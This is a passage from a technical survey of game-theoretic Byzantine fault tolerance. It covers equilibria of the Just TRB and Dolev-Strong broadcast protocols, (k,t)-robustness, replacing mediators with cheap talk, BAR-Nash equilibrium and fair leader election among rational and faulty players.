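| 3 | 0 | 24γ | 0 | 24γ |
| 2 | 1 | 16γ | 8γ | 24γ |
| 1 | 2 | 8γ | 16γ | 24γ |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, the total is 2n(n − 1)γ if the player has at least one friend. *BAR Primer* says that Byzantine players raise other players' costs by becoming their enemies, but its formula makes the two costs equal.

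Just TRB requires more messages than Dolev and Strong's protocol even when nothing goes wrong. With ten honest players, each one sends 180 messages per cycle under Just TRB, compared with 81 under Dolev and Strong's protocol.

### Why obeying is an equilibrium

A lost friend never returns and an enemy never stops being one, so each player's relationships eventually stop changing. The long-run average depends only on what happens after that point.

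An obedient player always keeps its non-Byzantine friends. Because the broadcasts succeed, it receives L + nD per cycle, minus at most C(n − f − 1, f).

There are too many possible deviations to check one by one, so Clement and colleagues group them by how many friends they leave the player with. They then suppose that f Byzantine players shun the deviating player from the start but otherwise follow the protocol. This gives the deviator at least f enemies, and any honest player it cheats will also shun it and become another enemy.

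If the deviator keeps at least one friend, it still pays at least C(n − f − 1, f) and receives at most L + nD, so it does no better than by obeying.

If a player has no friends, it expends nothing. But it never learns the other leaders' values, so it has to deliver "sender faulty" while the others deliver something else, and agreement fails. Agreement holds only in the broadcast it leads, where it sends nothing and everyone delivers "sender faulty", so it collects D once per cycle.

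Obeying is therefore an equilibrium if L + nD − C(n − f − 1, f) is at least D, or

L + (n − 1)D ≥ C(n − f − 1, f).

With n = 4 and f = 1, the condition becomes L + 3D ≥ 24γ. It holds in the example with L = 12γ and D = 5γ, where the left side is 27γ. An obedient player gets 12γ + 20γ − 24γ = 8γ per cycle in the worst case, and one who goes silent gets 5γ. If L were only 6γ, obeying would bring 2γ and silence would still bring 5γ, so the player would stop taking part. The condition is the same for every f from 1 to n − 2 because the cost of friendship does not depend on the number of enemies.

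One step of the proof needs correcting. Clement and colleagues state that replacing a friend with an enemy never lowers a player's costs, even if some of the other players are neither. But when n = 4, a player's cost is 16γ with two friends and no enemies, and 12γ with one friend and one enemy. The theorem still holds because its proof uses the inequality only when every other player is a friend or an enemy, and in that case the two costs are equal.

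The same game also has an equilibrium in which nobody sends anything and everyone always delivers "sender faulty". Agreement holds, so each player gets the full D in every broadcast. No player can gain by sending a value, since the others would ignore it. In the example, each player gets 20γ per cycle this way, compared with 8γ for obeying Just TRB. Obeying is better only if L exceeds 24γ. Players do so well in this equilibrium because the utility function gives them as much for agreeing that the leader is faulty as for delivering a real value. Players who could coordinate on an equilibrium might therefore choose this one.

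### An equilibrium with nothing to spare

The proof shows only that obeying is no worse than deviating. In the four-player example, dropping one friend leaves a player's costs at exactly 24γ. The player's only reason to keep the friend is the risk that a Byzantine leader will exploit the gap and make agreement fail. The model allows D to be zero, in which case only leaders benefit and this reason disappears. Clement and colleagues rely on the assumption that players obey when they have nothing to gain by deviating.

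Larger penances would give players a definite reason to obey. With n = 4, raising κ(1) to 5γ and κ(2) to 11γ would bring the cost per cycle to 26γ with one enemy and 30γ with two. A player's cost would then rise with each friend it dropped. But a single Byzantine player could now raise everyone else's costs by 2γ per cycle by staying silent, and the benefits would have to be larger for the protocol to be worth running.

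The balance also holds only if players don't care when they pay. Suppose Player 1 drops Player 2 just after Player 2 has led. Player 1 saves 2γ in each of the next four broadcasts and pays 8γ of penance in the fourth, when Player 2 leads again. The total savings equal the penance but start earlier. If Player 1 prefers money now to money later, or suspects that the service may close, it would rather drop Player 2 unless it is worried enough about a failure of agreement.

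Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011), in *Regret-freedom isn't free*, analyse a simpler repeated game in which players do discount the future. In each round, every player decides whether to send a message to each of the others. Each message sent or received lowers a player's payoff by γ, and a player gains b in any round in which at least q others send it a message. Up to t players are Byzantine. A gain one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1.

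Their strategy is to keep sending to everyone who has never skipped you, but to stop sending altogether once more than t players have done so. In the worst case, a player who skips one recipient brings down the whole system. The t Byzantine players skip the same recipient, who now counts t + 1 offenders and stops sending to anyone. If the Byzantine players then stop too, everybody counts t + 1 offenders, and all sending ends two rounds after the first skipped message. A player who fears the worst will therefore obey if

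b/γ ≥ [2(n − 1) − (1 − δ²)(q + t)] / δ².

With n = 10, t = 2 and q = 7, the benefit b must be at least 20.1γ if δ = 0.9, and at least 45γ if δ = 0.5. Impatient players are harder to deter because they care less about a later collapse.

### Players who do not expect the worst

In Dolev and Strong's protocol, a single lazy player keeps its full benefit whatever the Byzantine players do, and it sends fewer messages whenever the leader is honest. It therefore gains by being lazy under any beliefs about faults, unless it thinks Byzantine players would reward it for obeying.

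The equilibrium proof for Just TRB depends on pessimism, because it compares obeying with deviating while f Byzantine players shun the deviator. A player that goes by probabilities might instead believe that some faulty neighbour would keep sending it messages without getting any back. If it drops a friend at random and that friend shuns it, its costs stay the same. If the friend keeps sending, the player saves 2nγ per cycle. The only drawback is the risk of a failed agreement, which the player will consider small if it believes that Byzantine leaders are rare.

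Wong and colleagues show that protocols can still be equilibria for such players, but the benefits may have to be much larger. In one version of their game, players believe that Byzantine participants either never send anything or skip everyone at first and then punish anyone who does not send to them. Let ψ be the probability that there are exactly t Byzantine players and that a randomly chosen neighbour is not one of them. A strategy similar to the earlier one is an equilibrium if

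b/γ ≥ [2(n − 1) − q(1 − δ²ψ)] / (δ²ψ).

Take n = 10, t = 2, q = 7 and δ = 0.9 again. If a player is sure that two of the other nine are Byzantine, then ψ = 7/9 and b must be at least about 24γ. If it thinks the chance of two Byzantine players is only one in ten, b must be at least about 182γ. The threshold is higher when faults are rare because the system has messages to spare, so a player can skip one without much risk of causing a failure. Wong and colleagues did not look for the lowest possible thresholds, so the real requirement may be milder.

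### Two players can beat it

The equilibrium proof considers only one deviating player at a time, and Just TRB fails when two deviate together. Players 1 and 2 can agree to stop sending each other dummy messages and not to shun each other for it. Dummies never affect which value anyone delivers, so the agreement carries no risk, and no other player can see what the two send each other. With four players and no faults, each player sends each friend one dummy per broadcast, so the two partners cut their costs from 24γ to 20γ per cycle.

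Wong and colleagues found the same weakness in their own game, where partners can spare each other unnecessary messages without fear of punishment. They get an equilibrium that withstands coalitions of up to k players by setting q to n − t − 1, with k smaller than q, and requiring b to be large enough. If the t Byzantine players stay silent, each non-Byzantine player then needs a message from every other non-Byzantine player. Partners therefore have no spare messages to skip, and one who accepts fewer messages risks losing b.

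### The last broadcast

Shunning and penance work only if there are more broadcasts to come. If everyone knows that a broadcast is the last, no player has a reason to send dummies or penance, and players again do better with the lazy strategy. So the result against Dolev and Strong's protocol holds for a single broadcast, but the equilibrium proof for Just TRB does not. *Sustaining Cooperation in Dependable Systems* (Vilaça, 2016) describes the same pattern more generally, for settings where exchanging data uses players' resources. Selfish players who meet a fixed number of times can't sustain cooperation, but those who meet infinitely often can, because they can punish a deviation in later exchanges.

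*It's on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments* (Wong and Alvisi, 2010) examines the last exchange between two players, one of whom has data that the other wants. The second player can pester the owner with repeated requests, which lower both players' utility. The owner will send the data only to avoid being pestered later, and the other player will pester only if it expects to get the data later. In a game with a last round, one of them must be the last to act, and that player has no reason to do so. So if all players are rational or Byzantine, a rational owner never sends the data.

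Altruistic players change this, because pestering an owner who might be altruistic may work. A rational player will therefore try it, and a rational owner will send the data to avoid the requests. In Wong and Alvisi's simulations, this worked even with fewer than 10% altruistic players, when the network lost 5% of messages and more than half of the remaining players were Byzantine. But if altruists send the data every time someone asks, it takes an implausibly large share of them to make rational owners cooperate, and sometimes no share is enough. This is probably because a player whose first few requests go unanswered can then tell that the owner is not altruistic, and gives up.

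Just TRB does not use altruistic players this way. Its altruists follow the same rules as everyone else, including the rule to shun.

### Late and lost messages

Dolev and Strong's protocol needs synchrony even if every player is either honest or Byzantine. If a message with two signatures arrives in time at one honest player and a round late at another, the first accepts it and the second must reject it. The second can't make an exception, because it can't tell a delayed message from one that Byzantine players held back. Decentralized Thoughts adds that if somebody was offline, a player has no way to prove to them when a message arrived.

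Just TRB adds a further problem, since a lost message now looks like a deviation. If one message between two honest players disappears, the recipient shuns the sender forever, and the sender soon shuns the recipient. A Byzantine leader can then exploit the fact that they shun each other, as Player 4 did. With ten players, Just TRB uses 1,800 messages per cycle. If the network lost one message in a million, the first loss would come after about 5,600 broadcasts on average, or about an hour and a half at one broadcast per second.

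Wong and Alvisi show that rational players will not cooperate, even in a game without a last round, if messages can get lost and some Byzantine players never send their data or never stop pestering. After enough fruitless attempts, each rational player becomes convinced that the other is Byzantine and gives up. If the players of Just TRB agreed to forgive an occasional missing message, a rational player would skip as many messages as the others forgive and blame the network.

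## Equilibria that allow for coalitions and faulty players

Two players can gain by deviating together from Just TRB, and its equilibrium proof covers only players who expect the worst from Byzantine players. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) proposed a stricter standard called (k,t)-robustness, which requires that no coalition of up to k rational players can gain by deviating, whatever up to t Byzantine players do.

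The definition combines two simpler ones. Here uᵢ(σ, K→τ) is player i's utility when the players in K switch to the strategies τ and everyone else keeps playing σ.

### Coalitions

A later survey with the same title, by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, uses a small game to show a limitation of Nash equilibrium. Every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0.

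Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who alone switches to 1 gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. But two players who switch together get 2 each.

A profile σ is k-resilient if no group of up to k players has a joint deviation that makes all its members better off. In symbols, for every group K of at most k players and every joint deviation τ, at least one member i of K has

uᵢ(σ, K→τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

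A 1-resilient profile is a Nash equilibrium. Choosing 0 is 1-resilient in this game but not 2-resilient. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but for k ≥ 2 a game may have no k-resilient profile.

Now suppose Players 1 and 2 choose 1 and everyone else chooses 0. Players 1 and 2 get 2, the most anyone can get, so no deviation can make either of them better off. The others get 0, and would still get 0 if any of them also chose 1. This profile is therefore k-resilient for every k. But if Player 1 switched to 0 and Player 3 to 1, Player 3 would get 2 and Player 1 would get 0. Player 1 would not agree to this freely, but Player 3 might have threatened Player 1 or broken into its machine.

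Strong k-resilience excludes such cases by requiring the inequality to hold for every member of K, so that no member gains. Abraham and colleagues called this strong form "k-resilient" in 2006, but their later papers use that name for the weak form.

Members of a coalition may also share what they know. In an invented example, Player 1 sees the result of a coin toss, and Player 2 may guess it or pass. Both get 1 if Player 2 passes, 5 if it guesses correctly and −5 if it guesses wrongly. Without knowing the result, Player 2 does better to pass, because a guess is worth 0 on average. If Player 1 reveals the result, Player 2 can guess correctly and both get 5. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) found similar cases in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* and therefore let coalition members talk privately in their definition.

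### Players with unknown aims

Resilience assumes that even the deviating players want to raise their own utility, but real users are less predictable. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared no files, as one would expect of selfish people, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

In the survey's second game, n players are bargaining. If they all stay, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody has left gets 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. But if even one player leaves, for whatever reason, everyone who stays gets 0.

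A profile is t-immune if no group T of up to t players can make anyone outside T worse off. For every deviation τ and every player i outside T,

uᵢ(σ, T→τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Staying is not even 1-immune, whereas going home is t-immune for every t, since a player who goes home gets 1 whatever the others do. Going home is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who stays when everyone else goes home gets 0. But immunity only protects the payoffs that a profile gives the players, and when they all go home they get half as much as they could.

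### Combining the two

A profile can be 1-resilient and 1-immune and still give a rational player a reason to deviate if another player does. For example, we can change the first game so that a player who chooses 0 always gets 1, while a player who chooses 1 gets 2 if exactly one other player also chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. If everyone chooses 0, no single player gains by switching, and a player who switches harms nobody else. But if a Byzantine player chooses 1, a rational player can get 2 by also choosing 1.

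To be (k,t)-robust, a profile must be t-immune and also remain k-resilient whatever the Byzantine players do. For all groups K and T with no members in common, of at most k and t players, and for all deviations φ and τ, at least one member i of K has

uᵢ(σ, T→τ, K→φ) ≤ uᵢ(σ, T→τ).

In the strong form, the inequality must hold for every member of K. The 2006 definition required only this inequality, which still allows Byzantine players to do harm that the others cannot avoid. Later versions add t-immunity as a separate condition.

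A profile that is t-immune and strongly (k + t)-resilient is strongly (k,t)-robust. If only the faulty players T deviate, immunity guarantees that each player i in the coalition K gets at least uᵢ(σ). If K deviates too, there are at most k + t deviators, so resilience guarantees that i gets at most uᵢ(σ). Player i therefore gains nothing when K joins the deviation. In the modified game, choosing 0 does not meet these conditions because two players can gain by deviating together.

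Protocols that use cryptography can rarely meet the definition exactly, because a player might guess a secret key. If forging a signature would gain a player a million and the key has 128 bits, the expected gain from one guess is about 3 × 10⁻³³. The definition of ε-(k,t)-robustness therefore allows coalition members to gain up to ε by deviating, and usually allows Byzantine players to reduce the others' payoffs by up to ε. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli use this version for TRAP, their protocol that pays players to betray a coalition.

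### Replacing a mediator with conversation

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) point out in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* that Byzantine agreement is easy with a trusted mediator. Everyone sends the mediator their input, and the mediator sends back the majority value. The question is when players can replace the mediator by talking among themselves.

Game theorists call such conversation cheap talk because the messages are not binding and do not affect a player's utility, which depends only on the inputs and the final choices. A conversation implements a mediator's equilibrium if it is (k,t)-robust and leads to the same final choices with the same probabilities. In an asynchronous network, those probabilities also depend on the message delays, so the conversation must have the same set of possible outcomes as the game with the mediator, and it must be an equilibrium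 for every pattern of delays.

The players can do the mediator's calculation on numbers that they have split into shares, so that nobody sees the result until they pool their shares at the end. Suppose the result is 7, and four players hold points on the line 7 + 2x. Player 1 holds 9, Player 2 holds 11, Player 3 holds 13 and Player 4 holds 15. Any two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the result. (Real protocols use arithmetic in a finite field, so that one point alone reveals nothing.)

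If Player 2 reports 20 instead of 11, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four. The players therefore recover the 7. With only three players, every pair of points would give a different line, and nobody could tell which was right.

In general, the players use a polynomial of degree k + t, so that k + t deviators cannot work out the result from their own shares. Two different polynomials of this degree agree in at most k + t places, so a false one can match at most k + t true shares, plus up to k + t false shares reported by the deviators. The true polynomial matches at least n − (k + t) of the reported shares, so it always matches more than any false one if n − (k + t) > 2(k + t), or n > 3(k + t).

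Fewer players are enough if they have a punishment strategy, a way of acting that leaves every deviator worse off than in equilibrium. The players accept a polynomial only if it matches at least n − t shares, and otherwise carry out the punishment. The threat deters rational players from lying, so the players need to correct only the t Byzantine players' lies. A false polynomial matches at most 2(k + t) shares, so the players never accept one if n − t > 2(k + t), that is, if n > 2k + 3t.

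The threat of punishment must take effect before a liar learns the result. Otherwise, a player that prefers to learn the result while the others do not can lie in the final exchange and work out the answer from their true shares. Abraham and colleagues prevent this by repeating the exchange. In each round, the shares encode the real result with probability α and a recognisable dummy otherwise, and the players find out which only after pooling them. If anyone cheats in a dummy round, the others stop and nobody learns the result.

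Suppose a player values learning the result alone at 10, everyone learning it at 6 and nobody learning it at 0. Cheating is worth at most 10α, so the player obeys if α is at most 0.6. The designer must know the utilities to choose α. The number of rounds is also unpredictable, and Abraham and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in general when n is between 2k + 3t + 1 and 3k + 3t. If the conversation had a known last round, the threat of punishment would eventually stop deterring cheating, much as the threat of shunning does in the last broadcast of Just TRB.

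### How many players a conversation needs

The 2007 and 2018 papers give bounds for a range of conditions. "Exact" means players gain nothing by deviating, and "within ε" means they gain very little. The fourth column gives the smallest n for k = 2 and t = 1.

| Network | Bound | Also required | Smallest n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3(k + t) | nothing | 10 | exact |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 3t | known utilities, punishment | 8 | exact |
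| Synchronous | n > 2(k + t) | known utilities, broadcast channel | 7 | within ε |
| Synchronous | n > k + 3t | known utilities, cryptography | 6 | within ε |
| Synchronous | n > k + t | known utilities, cryptography, trusted key directory | 4 | within ε |
| Asynchronous | n > 4(k + t) | nothing | 13 | exact |
| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 4t | known utilities, punishment | 11 | exact |
| Asynchronous | n > 3(k + t) | a limit on the size of utilities | 10 | within ε |
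| Asynchronous | n > 2k + 3t | known utilities, stronger punishment | 8 | within ε |

All of these protocols also assume private channels between players or, if they use cryptography, a substitute for those channels. The players no longer have to trust a mediator, but they still have to trust the channels and, in one case, the directory of everyone's public keys.

Without punishment, an asynchronous network requires k + t more players than a synchronous one for an exact result. The players cannot wait to hear from everyone, because up to k + t of them may never send a message. Those they have not heard from may be honest players whose messages are late, while k + t of the others may be lying. These protocols use randomness, so Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's impossibility theorem, which covers only deterministic protocols, does not rule them out.

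The two asynchronous results with punishment depend on the unusual assumption that each player leaves a kind of will, with instructions to carry out the punishment if the conversation never ends. Wills are needed because, if the conversation stalls, a player waiting for a message can't know whether to punish anyone yet. Abraham and colleagues think this assumption suits some games but is less natural for Byzantine agreement.

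Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli summarise this work with two bounds, n > k + 2t for synchronous networks and n > 3(k + t) for asynchronous ones. Both bounds hold only within ε. The synchronous bound comes from the 2006 paper, where it also required cryptography, known utilities and a punishment strategy. The 2007 paper replaced that bound with the two cryptographic bounds in the table. For k = t = 1, the 2006 bound allows four players, but the 2007 paper proves that four players cannot always replace a mediator without a trusted key directory.

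Abraham and colleagues proved matching lower bounds for the first four synchronous rows. For example, when n ≤ 3(k + t), no protocol works for every game unless it can use both known utilities and a punishment strategy, or allows an approximation within ε and uses broadcast or cryptography. These bounds are for the hardest games, so a particular game may need fewer players.

The proofs use games in which replacing the mediator would solve a version of Byzantine agreement known to be impossible. The classical problem takes faults as given, but a rational player has to choose to misbehave, so the payoffs must reward misbehaviour exactly when it can break agreement.

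Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the bound for exact implementation in asynchronous systems is also tight. If n ≤ 4(k + t), some robust equilibria with a mediator cannot be implemented exactly without one.

### What happens when messages cost something

All of these results assume that sending a message does not lower a player's utility. Clement and colleagues considered systems in which every message lowers its sender's utility, the functionality requires at least one player to send a message to another, and any one player can crash without preventing the functionality. Terminating reliable broadcast is one such functionality. They proved that no protocol for such a system is (k,t)-robust if k and t are both at least 1, however many players there are.

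It is enough to prove this for k = t = 1, because larger coalitions and more Byzantine players only make the definition harder to meet. The survey by Abraham and colleagues gives the following argument.

Suppose a protocol σ achieves the functionality and is (1,1)-robust. Some player must send a message, so consider the first message in some run, which player i sends to player j. Let j be a Byzantine player who never sends anything. Since nobody sends a message before i does, i cannot tell that j is faulty, and it still sends its message.

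Player i could instead follow σ but never send anything to j. Because j is silent either way, the other players receive the same messages as before and the result is the same. But i sends at least one fewer message, which raises its utility when j is silent, so σ is not (1,1)-robust. If players toss coins to decide when to send, i sends the first message under σ with some positive probability, so deviating still raises its expected utility.

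The argument relies on choosing the first message. In their own proof, Clement and colleagues choose any message from i to j, but i might send a later message only in reply to j, and would then never send it if j stayed silent.

If messages are free, Dolev and Strong's protocol is (k,t)-robust, as Clement and colleagues also showed. As long as t is at most f, every broadcast succeeds whatever the Byzantine players do. Each rational player therefore gets D, and the leader gets L + D. These are the highest payoffs in the game, so no coalition of any size can improve on them, and no t players can reduce them.

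This requires players to care only about whether the broadcast succeeds. If a follower also preferred one value to another, it would not always get its highest payoff. A single player also loses nothing by using the lazy strategy, so players must still follow the protocol when they are indifferent.

### No regrets

A hypothetical example shows why robustness is so hard to achieve when sending messages reduces a player's utility. A player can send a message to neighbour A, neighbour B or both. Each copy sent reduces the player's utility by 1, and the player gains 10 if at least one working neighbour receives the message. At most one neighbour has crashed.

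| | Both work | A has crashed | B has crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send to both** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Send to A only** | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| **Send to B only** | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| **Send to neither** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sending to both A and B is the only way to be sure that the message gets through. But it is never the best choice in hindsight, because one copy would always have been enough. Sending to only one of them fails if that one has crashed. No strategy is best in all three columns, so none is (1,1)-robust.

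Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern argue that a guarantee of "no regrets" is attractive. If a protocol is (k,t)-robust, the players in a coalition never have reason to second-guess their decision, even if they later learn who the Byzantine players were and what they did. The designer doesn't need to know what players believe about faults. The guarantee resembles the classical requirement that a protocol work no matter what an adversary does.

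The objection is that players don't have this information when they choose. Fault tolerance depends on redundancy, and some redundancy, like insurance, will always look wasteful afterwards. Clement and colleagues conclude that the standard is too strong for any real system where sending messages reduces a player's utility and crashes are possible. Abraham and colleagues accept that the standard will be hard to meet in such systems and suggest that weaker guarantees may be enough in practice.

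The objection matters most when the cost of sending messages is a large part of players' payoffs, as in a backup or streaming service. If players could gain thousands of dollars from a fork and a message costs a fraction of a cent, treating messages as free is a reasonable approximation.

### Weaker standards

Clement and colleagues keep Nash equilibrium but replace uᵢ with what they call a Byzantine-aware utility, ūᵢ. For cautious players, such as those in the proof for Just TRB, this is the worst case:

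ūᵢ(σ) = min uᵢ(σ, T→τ),

where the minimum is over every group T of up to t players and every strategy τ they might use. In the relay example, the worst case is 8 for sending to both, −1 for sending to one and 0 for sending to neither. A cautious player therefore sends to both.

This standard gives up the guarantee of no regrets. It compares strategies by the payoff each yields under the Byzantine behaviour that is worst for that strategy, as if the Byzantine players could see the player's choice and respond. If they do something else, the player's strategy may be, in Abraham and colleagues' words, "painfully far from a best response".

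Players who think in probabilities use an average instead:

ūᵢ(σ) = Σ Pr(T, τ) uᵢ(σ, T→τ).

Let p be the probability that one of the two neighbours has crashed, with A and B equally likely to be the one. Sending to both is still worth 8, and sending to one is worth 9 − 5p on average, so the player sends to both only if p is above 20%. If p is 2%, the player sends one copy and the message is lost 1% of the time, so a protocol that relies on the second copy is not an equilibrium.

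The designer must therefore know what the players believe about faults. This may be possible for crashes, and Halpern and Vilaça take this approach, but it is much harder for deliberate attacks. A designer can also prepare for particular kinds of odd behaviour. For example, in systems where users pay for services with virtual money, some will hoard the money and others will work for nothing. Planning for these two types is like designing a protocol to tolerate crashes but not arbitrary faults.

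Approximate equilibrium still compares choices in hindsight but allows a small regret, up to ε. In the relay example, sending to both is never more than 1 worse than the best choice, so this choice is acceptable if ε is at least 1. Dolev and Strong's protocol also meets this weaker standard. With ten players, each sends at most two values to nine others, so if a message costs at most γ, a deviation saves at most 18γ per broadcast. Byzantine players also cannot raise anyone's costs by more than 18γ.

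The survey describes a live-streaming system by Li and colleagues in which no rational player can gain more than 10% by deviating. Allowing gains up to this limit made the system flexible enough to let users join and leave and to limit how much they upload, while still delivering video with almost no interruptions. Earlier systems that required exact equilibria had a fixed membership and made players send each other useless data to even out their costs.

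Approximate equilibrium gives no assurance about players who do pursue small gains. Abraham and colleagues argue that most people will not bother, since they would have to write new software or install a program that might be faulty or malicious. This argument is less convincing if, as Clement and colleagues feared, one person can write the program and everyone else can install it with a few clicks. The gains may also add up, because a saving of 18γ per broadcast becomes 18,000γ after a thousand broadcasts.

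### BAR-Nash equilibrium

Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, give a worst-case definition that includes all three kinds of player. Let F be the set of Byzantine players and G the set of rational ones, while everyone else follows the protocol. A profile σ is a BAR-Nash equilibrium if, for every player i in G and every alternative strategy φ,

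min uᵢ(σ, F→τ) ≥ min uᵢ(σ, F→τ, i→φ),

where each minimum is over all strategies τ of the Byzantine players. Only individual deviations count, so the definition does not protect against coalitions of rational players.

Reynouard and colleagues state that an equilibrium exists in a large class of games, including every finite game in which players may randomise. Once F is fixed, using the worst-case payoff turns the problem into an ordinary game among the rational players. A player's worst-case payoff from randomising between two strategies is at least the average of the two strategies' worst-case payoffs, because the Byzantine players must choose one response to the mixture. The standard existence proofs rely on this property. Equilibria rarely exist under a stronger notion that also resists coalitions and requires a best reply to every Byzantine strategy.

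The existence result is of limited use to a designer because it assumes a fixed division of the players into the three groups. In the relay example, if A is the Byzantine neighbour, the equilibrium is to send only to B, and vice versa. Reynouard and colleagues also define a version of the equilibrium that must hold for every division with given numbers of Byzantine and rational players, but no strategy in the relay example satisfies it with one Byzantine neighbour. Clement and colleagues' worst-case utility avoids the problem because it takes the minimum over both which players are Byzantine and what they do.

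Reynouard and colleagues apply their definition to block-voting committees where checking a block takes effort, as in Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues' model. They call an equilibrium globally stable if it survives any change in the numbers of Byzantine and rational players up to certain limits. In the standard protocol, the only globally stable equilibrium is for rational players to skip the checks. Fines make honest checking an equilibrium that survives small changes in these numbers. If the protocol also plants errors to catch players who approve blocks without checking, honest checking becomes globally stable.

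## Players who want their own value chosen

Suppose ten companies share a database and must decide together whether to commit a transaction or abort it. Each company prefers one decision, but would accept the other rather than have some companies commit while others abort. The companies don't mind sending messages, so their only reason to deviate from the protocol is to influence the decision.

A player's own value is its input, which is also the outcome it likes best. Halpern and Vilaça write β₀ for the player's utility if the group decides on that value, β₁ if it decides on another value, and β₂ if it reaches no consensus, with β₀ > β₁ > β₂. The examples below use β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.

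Fair consensus requires agreement, termination and a form of validity that lets the group decide only on a value some player started with. It also requires that if c of the n players hold a value v and do not crash, the group decides v with probability at least c/n. If seven of the ten companies want to commit, three want to abort and none crashes, the chance of committing must be at least 70% and the chance of aborting at least 30%. These minimums add up to 100%, so the chances must be exactly 70% and 30%. A majority vote is not fair, because it would always commit in this example.

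### Why the decision has to be a lottery

With three or more values, voting also encourages players to lie. Suppose two players favour A, two favour B, and a fifth favours C but likes B second best. The value with the most votes wins, and A wins ties. If the fifth player votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins, but if it votes for B, B wins three to two.

A rule is incentive-compatible if no player can get a better result by misreporting its preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and the rule follows any unanimous preference, the only incentive-compatible rule without randomness is a dictatorship, which always adopts one fixed player's favourite. Gibbard extended this to rules that use chance, showing that the incentive-compatible ones must be random dictatorships, which draw a player by lot and adopt its favourite. A player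 has no reason to lie under such a rule, because its report decides the outcome if it wins the draw and makes no difference otherwise.

A consensus protocol also turns preferences into a decision, so Halpern and Vilaça conclude that an equilibrium must implement a random dictatorship. The theorem does not cover a choice between 0 and 1, because it assumes that players may rank at least three outcomes in any order. Halpern and Vilaça count a failed consensus as the third outcome, but every player here ranks failure last. A majority vote between 0 and 1 is incentive-compatible without being a dictatorship. With only two values, a lottery is needed for fairness rather than for incentive compatibility.

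Bei and colleagues used the theorem to prove that if there are at least three values, a resilient protocol must have a dictator under every pattern of crashes. In a footnote, Halpern and Vilaça object that this is true only of protocols without randomness, and that Bei and colleagues do not restrict themselves to those. The result is correct where it appears, since Bei and colleagues define only deterministic protocols up to that point, but it does not cover the randomised protocol they present later. Halpern and Vilaça did not check which of Bei and colleagues' other results depend on it. One that does is the proof that no protocol can resist a single rational player if deviations may endanger consensus.

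Bei and colleagues also point out that no protocol with a dictator can be (k,t)-robust if t is at least 1. The dictator might be Byzantine and pick a value that the others dislike, even if a trusted mediator runs the protocol. Methods that replace a mediator with conversation among the players do not help here, because there is no robust equilibrium for them to reproduce.

### Drawing lots without faults

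A lottery is easiest to run if nobody crashes. *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) studies players who must choose one of themselves as leader and who never prefer having no leader to having one. *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model* (2017) notes that leader election is the special case of fair consensus where each player's value is its own identifier. Many classical protocols elect the player with the highest identifier, so a player who wants to lead can claim a high one.

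In a synchronous network that connects every pair of players, the protocol of Abraham and colleagues takes three rounds:

1. Each player sends its identifier to all the others.
2. Each player sends out the list of identifiers it has received. If the lists differ, the players stop and there is no leader.
3. Each player sends everyone a random number from 0 to n − 1. The sum of these numbers, modulo n, gives the leader's position on the list.

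Suppose nine of ten players collude and their numbers add up to 4 modulo 10. The tenth player's number is random, so the total modulo 10 is still equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. The colluders could send different numbers to different players, but then the others would disagree about the leader. The protocol therefore resists every coalition of fewer than n players.

This method relies on all players sending their numbers at the same time. Suppose a player needs the total to be 7. If it can wait until it has heard from the other nine, and their numbers add up to 4, it sends 3. In an asynchronous network, the others can't tell whether this player is waiting deliberately or is just slow. Abraham and colleagues therefore have each player split its number into secret shares and send one to every other player. The players reveal their shares only after everyone has confirmed receiving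 them, when it is too late to change a number.

This version resists coalitions of up to k players if n > 2k. If n ≤ 2k, no fair protocol can do so without cryptography, because two halves of the group could act like two people tossing a coin by exchanging messages, and one of them can always gain by cheating. With cryptography, players can commit to their numbers before revealing them. This works for any n > k, although a coalition may still gain a negligible amount.

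Lotteries are harder to protect if the players form a ring and can send messages only to their neighbours. In an early version of their work, Abraham and colleagues claimed that their protocol for an asynchronous ring resists any coalition of fewer than half the players. The protocol delays messages so that each player must send its own number before it has seen the others. Yifrach and Mansour showed in *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks* (2018) that about 2∛n well-placed colluders can choose the leader, which is 20 players in a ring of 1,000. The colluders do not generate numbers of their own, so the other players' numbers reach them early enough to influence the result. Abraham and colleagues accepted the correction. Yifrach and Mansour's own protocol resists coalitions of a size proportional to √n.

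The players must also know how many of them there are, or one player could enter the draw under two names. *The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (2019) finds that if players know only that the total lies in some range, with every number in it equally likely, a fair election is an equilibrium only if the range contains at most two numbers.

For example, suppose n is 10 or 11. An honest player wins 9.5% of the time on average. A player posing as two wins with probability 2/11 if n is 10, but if n is 11, the others count twelve names and abort. Its average chance is 9.1%, which is lower than an honest player's. If n could also be 12, an honest player would win 9.1% of the time and a player posing as two would win 11.6% of the time.

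### From a leader to a decision

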